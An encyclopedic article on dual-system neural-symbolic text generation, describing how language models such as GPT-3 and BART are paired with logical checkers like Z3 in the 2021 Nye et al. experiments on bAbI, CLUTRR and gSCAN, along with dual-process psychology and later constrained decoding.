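# Dual-system neural-symbolic generation: language models checked by logical rules

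## Language models, logical rules and the two-system idea

Dual-system neural-symbolic generation uses two programs to produce text. The generator, a language model, proposes a sentence, an answer or a step of reasoning. The checker tests the proposal against human-readable facts and rules, then accepts, rejects or repairs it. An intermediate step, formalization, translates English sentences into logical formulas. A language model usually does this too, and the translation introduces errors of its own. The name comes from psychology, where "System 1" means fast, intuitive thinking and "System 2" means slow, deliberate thinking. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, applied these labels to the two parts of a text generator.

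### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

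Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the kind of text people write. The training formula has no term for truth or contradiction. A well-trained model is unlikely to contradict an earlier sentence, because people seldom write that way, but the chance of at least one contradiction grows with the length of the text. If each sentence had a 2% chance of contradicting something before it, independently of the others, a fifty-sentence story would have only about a 36% chance of containing no contradictions.

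Early models did much worse than that. Nye and colleagues repeat some examples from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that Lake and Murphy published in 2020. Asked to complete "A dolphin is a", GPT-2 favored "mammal", "fish" or "bird" depending on small changes in the wording. It also gave unicorns four horns directly after implying that they have one. The network has no entry for unicorns that someone could correct.

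### Facts, rules and solvers

This three-sentence story is shortened from an example in the 2021 paper: "Mary traveled to the office. Daniel grabbed the apple. Mary dropped the apple."

Each sentence is good English. A reader stops at the last one because Daniel has the apple. For a program to stop there too, somebody has to write down what the reader knows. A fact is a statement about particular things, and a rule is a statement about everything of some kind. Five formulas are enough, all of them about the moment at which Mary lets go:

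1. holds(Daniel, apple)
2. drops(Mary, apple)
3. For all x and o: if drops(x, o), then holds(x, o)
4. For all x, y and o: if holds(x, o) and holds(y, o), then x = y
5. Daniel ≠ Mary

Formulas 2 and 3 imply holds(Mary, apple). Together with formulas 1 and 4, this implies that Daniel and Mary are the same person, which contradicts formula 5. Formula 5 is necessary, though it seems obvious, because without it "Daniel" and "Mary" could be two names for one person and there would be no contradiction. Formula 1 depends on the convention that things stay where they are until the text describes a move. Without that convention, Daniel could have handed the apple over between sentences, and a checker would have no grounds to reject the story.

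A set of formulas is satisfiable if some interpretation makes all of them true, where an interpretation fixes what the names refer to and which relations hold. A new sentence is consistent with a text if its formula and those already accepted are satisfiable together. A program that checks this is called a solver, and the most common one in this field is Z3. According to *Basic Commands*, a page of the Z3 guide, the solver returns "sat", "unsat" or, when it cannot decide, "unknown". After "sat", the user can ask for a model, which is an interpretation that makes all the formulas true. After "unsat", a proof or a core may be available to inspect, according to the Z3 project's slides *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*. A core is a subset of the formulas that is itself unsatisfiable. In the apple story, the core contains all five formulas but not Mary's trip to the office.

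Entailment is a stronger relation. Accepted formulas entail a statement if the statement is true in every interpretation that makes them all true. A solver can test this by adding the negation of the statement to the formulas and checking whether the result is unsatisfiable. *Propositional Logic*, another page of the guide, uses this method to prove that "p implies q" and "q implies r" together entail "p implies r". After the story's second sentence, "Mary does not hold the apple" is entailed. "Daniel is in the garden" is not, since the solver returns "sat" both for that statement and for its negation.

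Most of what a storyteller wants to write is, like Daniel's garden, neither entailed nor contradicted by the statements already accepted. A story checker therefore needs to test only for consistency, while a proof checker must test for entailment. The entailment test becomes useless once the accepted statements contradict each other, because adding any statement then gives "unsat" and every statement counts as entailed.

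Solving can be slow in the worst case, although a handful of formulas about an apple takes only a fraction of a second. With n yes-or-no statements there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and the exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic form of the problem, needs exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't help solvers in daily use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

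### Consistent, entailed, true, faithful

A solver can check whether statements are consistent and whether one follows from others, but it can check whether they are true only against the facts it has been given. *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models* (Gronchi and Perini, 2024) mentions "all apples are meat products" as a conclusion that people reject as unbelievable, whether or not it follows logically. That statement is consistent with "all meat products grow underground", and together they entail that all apples grow underground. All three statements are false, but a checker with no other facts about apples would pass them.

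A summary is faithful if its source text supports everything in it. If a newspaper prints the wrong date for a football match, a faithful summary repeats that date, and a summary that corrects it is unfaithful even though it is true. Consistency with the source is too weak a test, because a summary could add a singing crowd that the report never mentions without contradicting anything in the report. Faithfulness is closer to entailment, with the source as the accepted set, so testing it by logic requires correctly formalizing both the source and the summary.

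Language models have trouble distinguishing what is true from what sounds true, because the two mostly coincide in human writing. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted models with obviously true or obviously false claims, then tested them on surprising truths (a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year) and common misconceptions, where plausibility and truth differ. During training, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility instead of steadily improving.

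### The bat and the ball

Dual-process theory, which Jonathan Evans developed in the psychology of reasoning and Daniel Kahneman made famous, explains many human errors by how people divide work between two kinds of thinking. The standard example comes from Shane Frederick's 2005 cognitive reflection test. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

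When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people say the ball costs ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x is five cents. On the classic account, System 1 subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 and proposes the result. System 2, if it engages at all, checks that answer against both conditions and overrides it. In the solver's terms, the two premises contradict "ten cents" and entail "five cents".

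Nye and colleagues gave the problem to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and varied the total.

| Total price | GPT-3's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| $1.20 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| $1.30 | 30 cents | 15 cents |
| $1.70 | 70 cents | 35 cents |

Every answer is the total minus one dollar. Four prompts are a small sample, but Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, confirmed the pattern on 150 new variants of Frederick's three problems. A late version of GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to 86.7% of them and the right answer to 5.3%. The model solved all of the price problems once the researchers removed the "more than" phrase, so weak arithmetic was not the cause. Telling it to think step by step raised its score only to 18%.

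The same study found that GPT-4 answered 98.6% correctly, so the puzzle stopped being a good argument for checkers fairly soon after 2021. The tendency to favor the intuitive answer has not quite gone away, though. Wen and colleagues tested copies of the open model OLMo3 saved at different points in its pre-training. They compared the probabilities of the intuitive and correct answers, with no written reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version kept switching between the two, even late in training, while the 7-billion version mostly favored the intuitive one.

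Searching through longer reasoning does not always help, either. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a system in which a small neural predictor scores candidate lines of reasoning and the search follows those with the best scores. On the bat-and-ball problem, the predictor can give a high score to the intuitive but wrong subtraction, and the search may then never reach the algebra. One remedy the paper proposes is an explicit algebraic check at the end.

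### Whether there are two systems at all

Güss and Powell (2026) still rank dual-process theory among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, but it has long had serious critics. *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (Keren and Schul, 2009) questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence that the systems exist. Evans and Stanovich (2013) opened their defense of the theory with a page of quotations from such critics. Critics often object that the properties usually attributed to each system need not occur together. For example, a process can be fast without being unconscious, or effortful without following rules.

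According to *The dual-process turn* (2016), Evans and Stanovich partly conceded to critics by replacing the two systems with two types of process. Type 1 processes run autonomously, while Type 2 processes use working memory and let a thinker entertain a supposition without believing it. The paper argues that this version also fails. In *The mythical number two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh denied that mental phenomena sort into two types at all. Gordon Pennycook and other dual-process theorists replied in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that contemporary theorists had already rejected some of what the critics attacked.

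The strongest evidence against the textbook story comes from the bat-and-ball problem itself. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews experiments in which people first answer immediately, under time pressure or while memorizing something, and then answer again with time to think. Those who finally answer five cents often gave that answer the first time, without a slow System 2 having to correct them. In one of the largest studies he cites, constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of classic problems only from 62% to 52%. De Neys leaves open whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and asks instead how a thinker knows when to start deliberating. If System 2 steps in whenever its answer differs from System 1's, it must already have computed its answer.

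This puzzle hardly arises for a text generator, because a few solver calls take little compute and the checker can run on every sentence. De Neys objects to the human equivalent, a System 2 that is always on, because deliberation takes people a lot of effort.

The correctness of a checker's verdict depends only on logic, so it would stand even if psychologists abandoned the two-system theory. Srinivasan, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design*, give practical reasons for such neural-symbolic hybrids: engineers can build them from existing modules, maintain them more easily and study each part under controlled conditions. Gronchi and Perini do want engineers to read the psychology, but only as inspiration, because a good theory of human thought must also predict human mistakes, which engineers would not want to build in.

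Riedmiller (2025) goes further in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, arguing that neural networks are by nature System 1, that symbolic programs are System 2, and that intelligence requires both. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead treats intuition as a language model's immediate reply and deliberation as a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps written before an answer) from the same model. If Riedmiller is right, every capable system will need a symbolic part. Even if not, a separate checker applies the same written rule in the same way each time, which a longer chain of thought does not.

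### What existed before 2021

Nye and colleagues place their work in an existing family of generate-and-rerank methods, in which one model produces several candidates and another ranks them. Researchers had already used the approach for images, general text and dialogue. The scores usually measured broad qualities such as overall coherence or safety, so a candidate that read well could rank first even if it contained one logical error.

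Dialogue researchers had targeted contradictions more directly. In 2018 Welleck and colleagues trained a neural classifier to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and used it to rerank a chatbot's possible replies. This caught many contradictions without hand-written rules, but it required labeled entailments and contradictions from the same domain. The classifier's output is also itself a statistical guess, with no proof or core to inspect when it is wrong.

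Other groups built constraints into the writing process. Martin and colleagues (2018) parsed the sentences of a story into events and planned the next event before putting it into words. Miao and colleagues (2019) made random edits to a sentence and rejected those that broke a constraint, for tasks such as paraphrase and grammatical correction. NeuroLogic decoding (Lu and colleagues, 2020) steers a language model toward text that contains required words and avoids forbidden ones. Its logic applies to words, so a ban on "apple" would block a sentence in which Mary drops the apple, but also one in which Daniel eats it. Nye and colleagues wanted a ban that depends on who is holding the apple.

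## The 2021 dual-system model: how it worked and what it achieved

Nye and colleagues presented their model in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They wanted to improve existing language models without retraining them. They also ruled out training the checker on examples of contradictions, which Welleck's dialogue classifier had needed, because people can apply a new rule as soon as they are told it. Their system instead uses a very small amount of hand-written logical knowledge.

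The system writes a story one sentence at a time, in four steps:

1. The generator proposes the next sentence.
2. GPT-3 translates the sentence into a short formal statement, guided by a few examples in its prompt.
3. A program compares the statement with a minimal world model, which is a small record of the facts so far and the rules they must obey.
4. If the statement fits, the sentence joins the story and the program updates the record. If not, the system discards the sentence and draws another.

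This is rejection sampling. Write P(y | c) for the generator's probability of sentence y after story c, and A(c) for the set of sentences that the checker accepts at that point. The checked system then writes an acceptable sentence y with probability

$$P_{\text{checked}}(y\mid c)=\frac{P(y\mid c)}{\sum_{y'\in A(c)}P(y'\mid c)}$$

and never writes any other. Acceptable sentences keep their relative probabilities, so the text keeps the generator's style. The denominator is the chance that a single draw passes. If that chance is one half, the system needs two draws per sentence on average, and if it is close to zero the loop hardly ever ends.

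After a rejection, the generator gets no feedback and samples again from the same distribution. The system never goes back to change an earlier sentence. Nye and colleagues chose this simple search to show that the idea works without a more sophisticated one.

### A bAbI sentence in the Python checker

The first experiment used bAbI, a set of twenty question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). A simulator resembling a text adventure game generates the stories by turning each character's actions into sentences. Characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. Nye and colleagues used task 2, in which a reader has to combine two facts to locate an object. For example, if John has picked up the football and is in the playground, the football is in the playground.

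GPT-3 served as both generator and translator. The generation prompt contained ten example stories. The translation prompt named three commands (pickup, drop and go) and gave eight sentences with their translations, such as "Kevin put down the pie there", which becomes drop(Kevin, pie).

Suppose the story so far is "John went to the bedroom. John picked up the apple. Mary travelled to the office." The checker, which is less than 200 lines of Python, then holds this record:

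| Name | Location | Possession |
|---|---|---|
| John | bedroom | holds the apple |
| Mary | office | holds nothing |
| apple | bedroom | John has it |

GPT-3 now proposes "Mary took the apple there." The translation is pickup(Mary, apple). Every command has preconditions, and for pickup they amount to this:

```python
def pickup(person, obj):
    if obj.location is not None and obj.location != person.location:
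        raise Violation("object is in another room")
    if obj.holder is not None:
        raise Violation("somebody already has it")
    person.inventory.append(obj)
```

The apple is in the bedroom and Mary is in the office, so the first test fails and the system discards the sentence. If Mary had walked to the bedroom first, the second test would have failed because John still has the apple. Suppose the next sampled sentence is "Daniel went back to the garden." Daniel is new to the story, so the program creates an entry for him, places him in the garden and accepts the sentence.

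Missing information never causes a rejection. The first test applies only to objects with a recorded location, and the apple had none before John picked it up. The record also includes facts that the story doesn't state. When John walks to the kitchen, the go command moves his whole inventory with him, so the apple is now in the kitchen too. GPT-3 alone would have to infer this from the full text of the story.

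### What the bAbI scores measure

The system can also use the record to answer questions about a finished story. GPT-3 translates each sentence of the story, then translates a question such as "Where is the apple?" into queryObjLoc(apple), and the program looks up the location. This method answered all 200 held-out tasks correctly, compared with 29.0% for GPT-3 alone.

Nye and colleagues also tried a neural checker to see whether hand-written rules were necessary. They used RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to detect entailment and contradiction. It was similar to Welleck's classifier, but its training included no examples from the domain. RoBERTa ranked ten of GPT-3's candidates by how strongly the story seemed to entail them, and the system used the top one, which raised accuracy only to 32.5%.

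The perfect score needs careful interpretation because GPT-3 does none of the reasoning that produces it. GPT-3 only translates, and bAbI makes translation easy. Weston and colleagues report a vocabulary of about 150 words, with typically four characters, six places and three objects. The simulator that generates their stories varies the wording by replacing "get" with "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and "drop" with "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". The translation prompt includes examples of all these verbs except "discarded". The simulator also has constraints, such as preventing characters from taking an object that someone already has or dropping one they do not hold. The Python world model therefore rebuilds part of the simulator, and GPT-3 recovers the simulator's commands from the stories.

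The comparison still shows that a model that fails to keep track of an apple can reliably translate sentences into logical form. A successor system in 2023 built on this by leaving the deduction to a logic program.

For story writing, GPT-3 produced 50 stories line by line, and the system redrew each sentence until it passed the checker. GPT-3 had ten correct stories in its prompt and imitated their style well, but the checker still rejected 53.1% of the sentences it proposed, so an accepted sentence took a little over two draws on average. Every story needed at least one redraw. Some of the rules matter less to readers than others. One forbids a person to "go" to a room they are already in, a mistake most people would overlook. Because of the redraws, the finished stories contain no violations by construction, so the rejection rate shows how much GPT-3 needed the check but little about how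 good the finished stories were.

### A family sentence in Z3

The second experiment instead used English written by people. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of short stories about families, each with a question about how two of the characters are related. In one, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Brett is related to Jim, and the answer is that Brett is Jim's grandfather.

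To make the stories, software generates a family tree and picks a chain of facts from it. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 short passages, each expressing one to three such facts. The software replaces the names with placeholders and joins passages into longer stories. Crowd workers with a time limit solved 85% of the puzzles with two relations in the chain and 41% of those with six, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved all the puzzles.

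Nye and colleagues adapted the benchmark, originally a reading test, to test writing. GPT-3 was too unreliable as a generator here and often returned an empty string, so they replaced it with BART, a much smaller language model. They fine-tuned BART on CLUTRR stories of two to four sentences, while the checker needed no training. Because BART had trained on the kind of text it had to write, it was a stronger baseline than a general-purpose model with a prompt.

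GPT-3 also did the translation. It translated better into English-like sentences, such as "Bob is Joe's father", than into code-like ones, such as father(Bob, Joe), so the researchers asked for the English form and converted it afterwards. GPT-3 translated sentences with no family relation as "None". The program ignored relations outside its list, such as friendship.

The checker itself is a set of rules in Z3, the solver from the apple story. In its notation, child(x, y) means that the child of x is y, and inv_child is the inverse relation, so inv_child(y, x) means that the parent of y is x. SO stands for "significant other", and un covers both uncles and aunts. One story from the experiment begins with Marie, her husband Robert, and Marie's son Allan, who hates fishing. The record contains two facts:

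- SO(Marie, Robert)
- child(Marie, Allan)

BART then proposed "Allan and his uncle Robert went to the park." GPT-3's translation adds un(Allan, Robert), and four rules are enough to refute it:

1. For all x and y: SO(x, y) if and only if SO(y, x)
2. For all x, y and z: if SO(x, z) and child(z, y), then child(x, y)
3. For all x and y: child(x, y) if and only if inv_child(y, x)
4. For all x and y: if un(x, y), then not inv_child(x, y)

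Rule 1 reverses the marriage relation, giving SO(Robert, Marie). Rule 2 combines this with child(Marie, Allan) to give child(Robert, Allan), and rule 3 restates it as inv_child(Allan, Robert), which means that Robert is Allan's parent. But rule 4, applied to the new sentence, implies that Robert is not Allan's parent, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the system samples another sentence. The replacement, "Allan and his aunt, Beverly, went to Disney World", passes the check.

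The researchers adapted their rules from the CLUTRR benchmark. Sinha and colleagues wrote the CLUTRR rules to derive relations, for example that a child's child is a grandchild. Such rules can keep adding relations without ever producing a contradiction, so the researchers had to add prohibitions for the checker to use. The published list has three: nobody is their own ancestor, nobody is their own sibling, and a parent cannot also be an aunt or uncle. All the rejections in the experiment come from combining one of these with the derivation rules.

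The rules do not hold for all real families. In *Hamlet*, Claudius is Hamlet's uncle and marries Hamlet's mother. Rule 2 makes him Hamlet's parent, but under rule 4 a parent cannot be an uncle, so the checker would reject this plot.

Another rule on the list causes trouble in much more ordinary families. Under this rule, any grandparent of a person's child is that person's parent, which is wrong for in-laws. If a married couple has a daughter, Zoe, and Anne is her father's mother, the rule makes Anne the mother of Zoe's mother too. Zoe's parents are then brother and sister, so her mother is also her aunt, which breaks rule 4. The solver can avoid this contradiction only by treating husband and wife as one person, unless a formula like "Daniel ≠ Mary" in the apple story forbids it. The same problem arises with Aunt Beverly, because the rules require her to share a parent with one of Allan's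 parents. The system accepted her, so presumably nothing in the program forced Marie and Robert to be two people.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their data oversimplify kinship. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that about 47% of the CLUTRR questions it tested depend on a step whose official answer also allows a step-family or in-law reading. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) presents nine short stories for which the benchmark's own rules derive two different answers.

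### How many errors the redraws removed

Nye and colleagues generated stories under two conditions. In the first, the opening sentence came from the CLUTRR test set and the system wrote the rest of the prompt. In the second, the whole prompt came from the test set. They allowed up to ten draws per sentence. The table gives the share of lines and whole stories in which the checker found no error, first for BART alone and then with redraws. It also includes the neural scorer, which in this experiment rejected sentences it gave more than a 0.9 probability of containing a contradiction.

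| Prompt | Checker | Lines without a detected error | Stories without a detected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the system | Z3 rules | 71.9% → 96.3% | 36.4% → 93.5% |
| Written by the system | Neural scorer | 73.3% → 98.4% | 40.2% → 94.8% |
| From the dataset | Z3 rules | 82.8% → 97.1% | 60% → 96.1% |
| From the dataset | Neural scorer | 82.9% → 100% | 57.1% → 100% |

Each checker here also scores the output it filtered. The rise from 36.4% to 93.5% of stories passing means that ten draws were usually enough to find a sentence the rules allow. It doesn't show that the stories got better, because a sentence can also pass when a mistranslation hides an error or when the sentence mentions no family relation. "They had a wonderful time" translates to "None" and adds nothing to check, so a generator that wrote only such sentences would score 100%.

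The neural scorer looks like the better checker on these figures. It rejected about as many of BART's first attempts as the rules did, and it passed even more of the final lines, between 98% and 100%.

### Why ten draws were not enough

With prompts that the system wrote, the rules rejected 28.1% of BART's lines. If every draw failed independently with that probability, the chance of ten failures in a row would be

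$$0.281^{10}\approx 0.000003$$

or about three lines in a million. In fact 3.7% of lines still contained an error after ten draws, more than ten thousand times as many. The researchers also tried a budget of five draws. Independence predicts that 0.18% of lines would remain bad, and the actual figure was 5.4%.

The draws are independent given the context (the story so far), but the chance q that a single draw fails varies between contexts. After n draws, the share of bad lines is the average of qⁿ over all contexts, and a few contexts with q close to 1 soon make up most of that average.

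Comparing the two budgets gives a rough estimate of how difficult those contexts are. Of the lines that had failed five times, about 69% (3.7/5.4) failed another five times, which corresponds to a failure chance of about 93% on each draw. All three figures fit a simple mixture in which a draw fails 93% of the time in 8% of contexts and 23% of the time in the other 92%. In this mixture, five draws repair practically all the ordinary contexts, and nearly all the remaining failures come from the difficult ones.

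By the same reasoning, getting below 1% of bad lines would take at least 28 draws per sentence. Any other mixture of failure rates that matched the results at five and ten draws would need as many or more, because a wider spread leaves more sentences that still fail after many draws. Allowing more draws is therefore a poor remedy. Doubling the limit from five to ten rescued fewer than two lines in a hundred.

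A context like this could arise in two ways. The story may have reached a point where BART's most probable continuations all break a rule, for instance because the only names available belong to people whose relations the story has already fixed. Or GPT-3 may have mistranslated an earlier sentence and added to the record a false fact that every sensible continuation contradicts. Sampling more sentences from BART helps little with the first problem and makes the second worse, because any sentence that passes has to agree with the false fact.

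### What readers preferred

Nye and colleagues then collected human judgments, which did not depend on either checker. They recruited 101 participants online and excluded 21 for failing a quiz on the instructions, missing more than one of five filler questions, or finishing too quickly. The remaining 80 formed four groups of roughly twenty, one for each combination of prompt type and checker.

Each participant saw 20 to 26 short prompts, each with two continuations, and chose the continuation that made more sense. One was a sentence from BART that the checker had rejected, and the other was a sentence it had accepted. In one trial, Robert has a brother named Antonio and a daughter named Elsie, and the rejected sentence has Elsie babysitting "her younger brother, Antonio". The instructions told participants that a repeated name within a trial always meant the same person, which is also how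 the checker treats names.

| Prompt | Preferred the rule-checked sentence | Preferred the neurally checked sentence |
|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | 84% | 51% |
| Written by the system | 79% | 58% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 84% figure is 77% to 89%. The neural scorer's intervals, 40% to 64% and 48% to 68%, both include 50%, so participants' choices between the sentences it accepted and those it rejected were consistent with chance. Yet the scorer had approved nearly all of its own final lines. The experiment clearly shows that a checker's pass rate on its own output is no evidence of quality, since the two checkers had almost the same rejection rates but only one rejected the right sentences.

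The percentages apply only to sentences on which BART and the checker disagreed, because the researchers showed readers only those. The two agreed on most lines. On the prompts that the system wrote, the share of lines without a detected error rose by 24 points, so the checker replaced about 24 lines in every hundred with an acceptable one. If readers preferred 79% of these replacements, a rough estimate of the overall effect is that about 19 lines in every hundred got better and 5 got worse.

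Those five reflect the whole process, from BART's replacement through GPT-3's translation to the kinship rules. A participant may have preferred the rejected sentence because GPT-3 mistranslated it, because it broke a rule that real families also break, or because the replacement was dull. The test also asked which sentence made more sense, and participants could easily choose one with no family facts in it.

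BART is small by present standards, but the kinship rules also help much stronger models. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) corrected reasoning steps that broke a composition rule. On CLUTRR questions with eight to ten relations, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 59.9% to 75.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 56.9% to 71.4%. The gains were smaller on short chains of relations.

### Checking actions instead of sentences

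The third experiment uses commands instead of stories. They come from gSCAN, a benchmark that Ruis, Andreas and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020). An agent stands on a small grid among colored circles, squares and cylinders of different sizes. It receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and must output the right sequence of actions, such as turning, walking, pushing and pulling. One test set resembles the training data, and each of the others contains something the training data left out. Ruis and colleagues' neural baseline scored 97.7% on the first. It scored 0% both when the target lay in a direction that never occurred in training and when it had seen the adverb "cautiously" in only one training example.

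Nye and colleagues used the neural network from *Think before you act* (Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt, 2020), which outputs a sequence of actions and a prediction of which grid cell contains the target. Training on both had already improved the actions. The 2021 paper adds a check at test time that the actions lead to the predicted cell. If they don't, at least one of the outputs is wrong, more likely the actions, because a single cell is much easier to predict than a whole route.

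The network predicts the target cell and its single best action sequence. An exact simulator of the grid then carries out the actions. If the agent passes through the predicted cell and stays on the grid, the system accepts the sequence. If not, it samples up to 50 more sequences and applies the same test. The agent doesn't have to stop at the cell, because pushing or pulling an object takes the agent somewhere else.

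This table gives the percentage of commands for which the whole action sequence was right, with networks trained on 5,000 and on 20,000 examples.

| Test set | New at test time | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | 57.2 → 74.7 | 88.6 → 95.2 |
| Yellow squares | commands name the color of a yellow square | 68.1 → 81.3 | 89.1 → 94.2 |
| Red squares | a red square is the target | 64.9 → 78.1 | 87.8 → 93.2 |
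| Relativity | a size-2 circle counts as "small" | 41.0 → 53.6 | 62.5 → 68.9 |
| Class inference | pushing a heavy square, after only pulling it | 68.1 → 76.2 | 89.4 → 96.6 |
| Novel direction | the target lies to the southwest | 0.0 → 0.01 | 0.0 → 0.02 |
| Adverb, one example | "cautiously", after a single example | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Adverb to verb | a known adverb with a new verb | 20.8 → 21.8 | 19.9 → 21.4 |

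Nye and colleagues emphasize the benefit of the check when training data are scarce. The gain on the random test set was larger in percentage points with 5,000 training examples (17.5) than with 20,000 (6.6), but much of that difference arises because the better-trained network has fewer errors left to fix. The check removed 41% of the errors with 5,000 examples and 58% with 20,000, so it became more effective with more data, probably because the prediction of the target cell also improved.

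A checker can only select from the sequences the network generates, and the last three rows show how this limits any method that only filters. In the novel-direction test, the network never produced a walk to the southwest in training, and even 51 attempts per command almost never include a correct sequence.

The adverbs pose a second obstacle. To walk cautiously, the agent has to look left and right before each step. The check covers only where the agent goes, so a walk to the correct cell passes at the first attempt and ends the search even if the agent didn't look both ways. A rule about looking both ways would have caught the mistake, but it would not have helped a network that never produces a cautious walk after one example.

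This checker also differs from the other two in what it relies on. In the CLUTRR experiment, GPT-3 could misreport what a sentence said, but the rules came from people. Here the simulator is exact, but the target cell is a guess by the same neural network whose actions are being tested. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt measured the accuracy of this guess with the full training data and the version of the network that Nye and colleagues adopted. It was right 100% of the time on random commands, 94% on yellow squares, 90% on red squares and only 58% on relativity. When the network picks the wrong circle, the check rejects correct routes, and sampling continues until it produces a route to the wrong one.

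Also in 2021, Qiu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* that a general-purpose Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, did well on most of the benchmark's test sets and beat earlier specialized approaches. They also found that these models needed surprisingly many examples to learn such a narrow set of commands, so the case for a checker was still strongest where training data were scarce.

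### The limits that the researchers stated

Nye and colleagues recommend their method for tasks that need natural, learned writing and also have a few critical rules that someone can state exactly, such as family relations or a conversation about a team's schedule. They expect it to help less with poetry, where the constraints are hard to put into words. It is also poorly suited to tasks with many constraints, because a person has to write each one by hand. They think a simple world model can be enough for a complicated subject if only a few variables matter.

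Their other technical worry was that translation would be harder in a richer domain, where a prompt might need more examples than GPT-3's input could hold, or the sentences might be too complex for it to translate accurately. Current models accept far longer prompts, which has eased the first problem more than the second.

The researchers also warn that strict rules can do harm if they express a culture's assumptions instead of logic. The kinship rules come close to this because they oversimplify who counts as a parent. The researchers respond that an explicit rule is at least easier to find and correct than the same assumption inside a neural network.

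The researchers suggested that future versions of the system could learn and update the world model, which only a programmer could change in the 2021 version. They also proposed training a neural checker on the rule-based checker's verdicts, which might let it catch subtler contradictions.

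## Writing under rules after 2021: search, decoding and stories

The 2021 loop can get stuck in difficult contexts. Even when every redraw succeeds, it produces some stories too often and others too rarely, which is harder to notice.

### How redrawing single sentences biases a story

Suppose a generator begins half of its stories with "Mary went to the market" and the other half with "Mary locked herself in an empty cellar". Neither opening contradicts anything, so the checker accepts both. The generator's continuations are consistent 90% of the time after the market opening but only 10% of the time after the cellar opening, because it keeps adding people Mary could not have met in the cellar.

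The 2021 loop keeps its opening and redraws the continuation until one passes, so half of the finished stories take place in the cellar. A system that instead discards every whole story containing a contradiction would keep 45 market stories and 5 cellar stories out of 100 complete drafts. This 90:10 split is the ratio in which the generator itself writes consistent stories.

Write Z(c) for the chance that a single draw passes after context c, and Z for the share of complete drafts that are consistent. The two procedures then produce a given consistent story with these probabilities:

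$$P_{\text{sentence by sentence}}=\prod_{t}\frac{P(y_t\mid c_t)}{Z(c_t)}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{whole story}}=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{t}P(y_t\mid c_t)$$

Whole-story rejection divides every story's probability by the same number, so the ratios between stories don't change, whereas sentence-by-sentence rejection divides by a number that depends on the story. Context c takes 1/Z(c) draws on average, so the sentence-by-sentence procedure favors stories that pass through contexts needing more draws. The cellar takes ten draws and the market 1.1, and this ninefold difference turns 90:10 into 50:50.

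Rejecting whole stories removes the bias but soon takes too much computation. At the rejection rate of GPT-3's bAbI stories, a system that discarded a ten-sentence story whenever any sentence failed would need about 1,900 complete drafts per story. The problem is worse in chemistry, where Srinivasan and colleagues put the number of possible small molecules at up to 10⁶⁰. Later methods try to approximate the proportions that whole-story rejection would produce, using a manageable amount of computation.

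### Checking every token

Constrained decoding checks the output as the model writes it. Before the model samples each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. *Guiding Large Language Models to Generate Computer-Parsable Content* (2024) traces this line of work to PICARD, which Torsten Scholak and colleagues at ElementAI proposed in 2021. According to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), the technique has since become standard in commercial systems that must return valid database queries or JSON, a common data format.

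A grammar can check whether a program is well formed, but it can't catch errors such as dividing a word by a number. Type-constrained code generation, which appeared in 2025, also catches such errors. A partial program passes only if it can be completed so that every operation gets the kind of data it needs.

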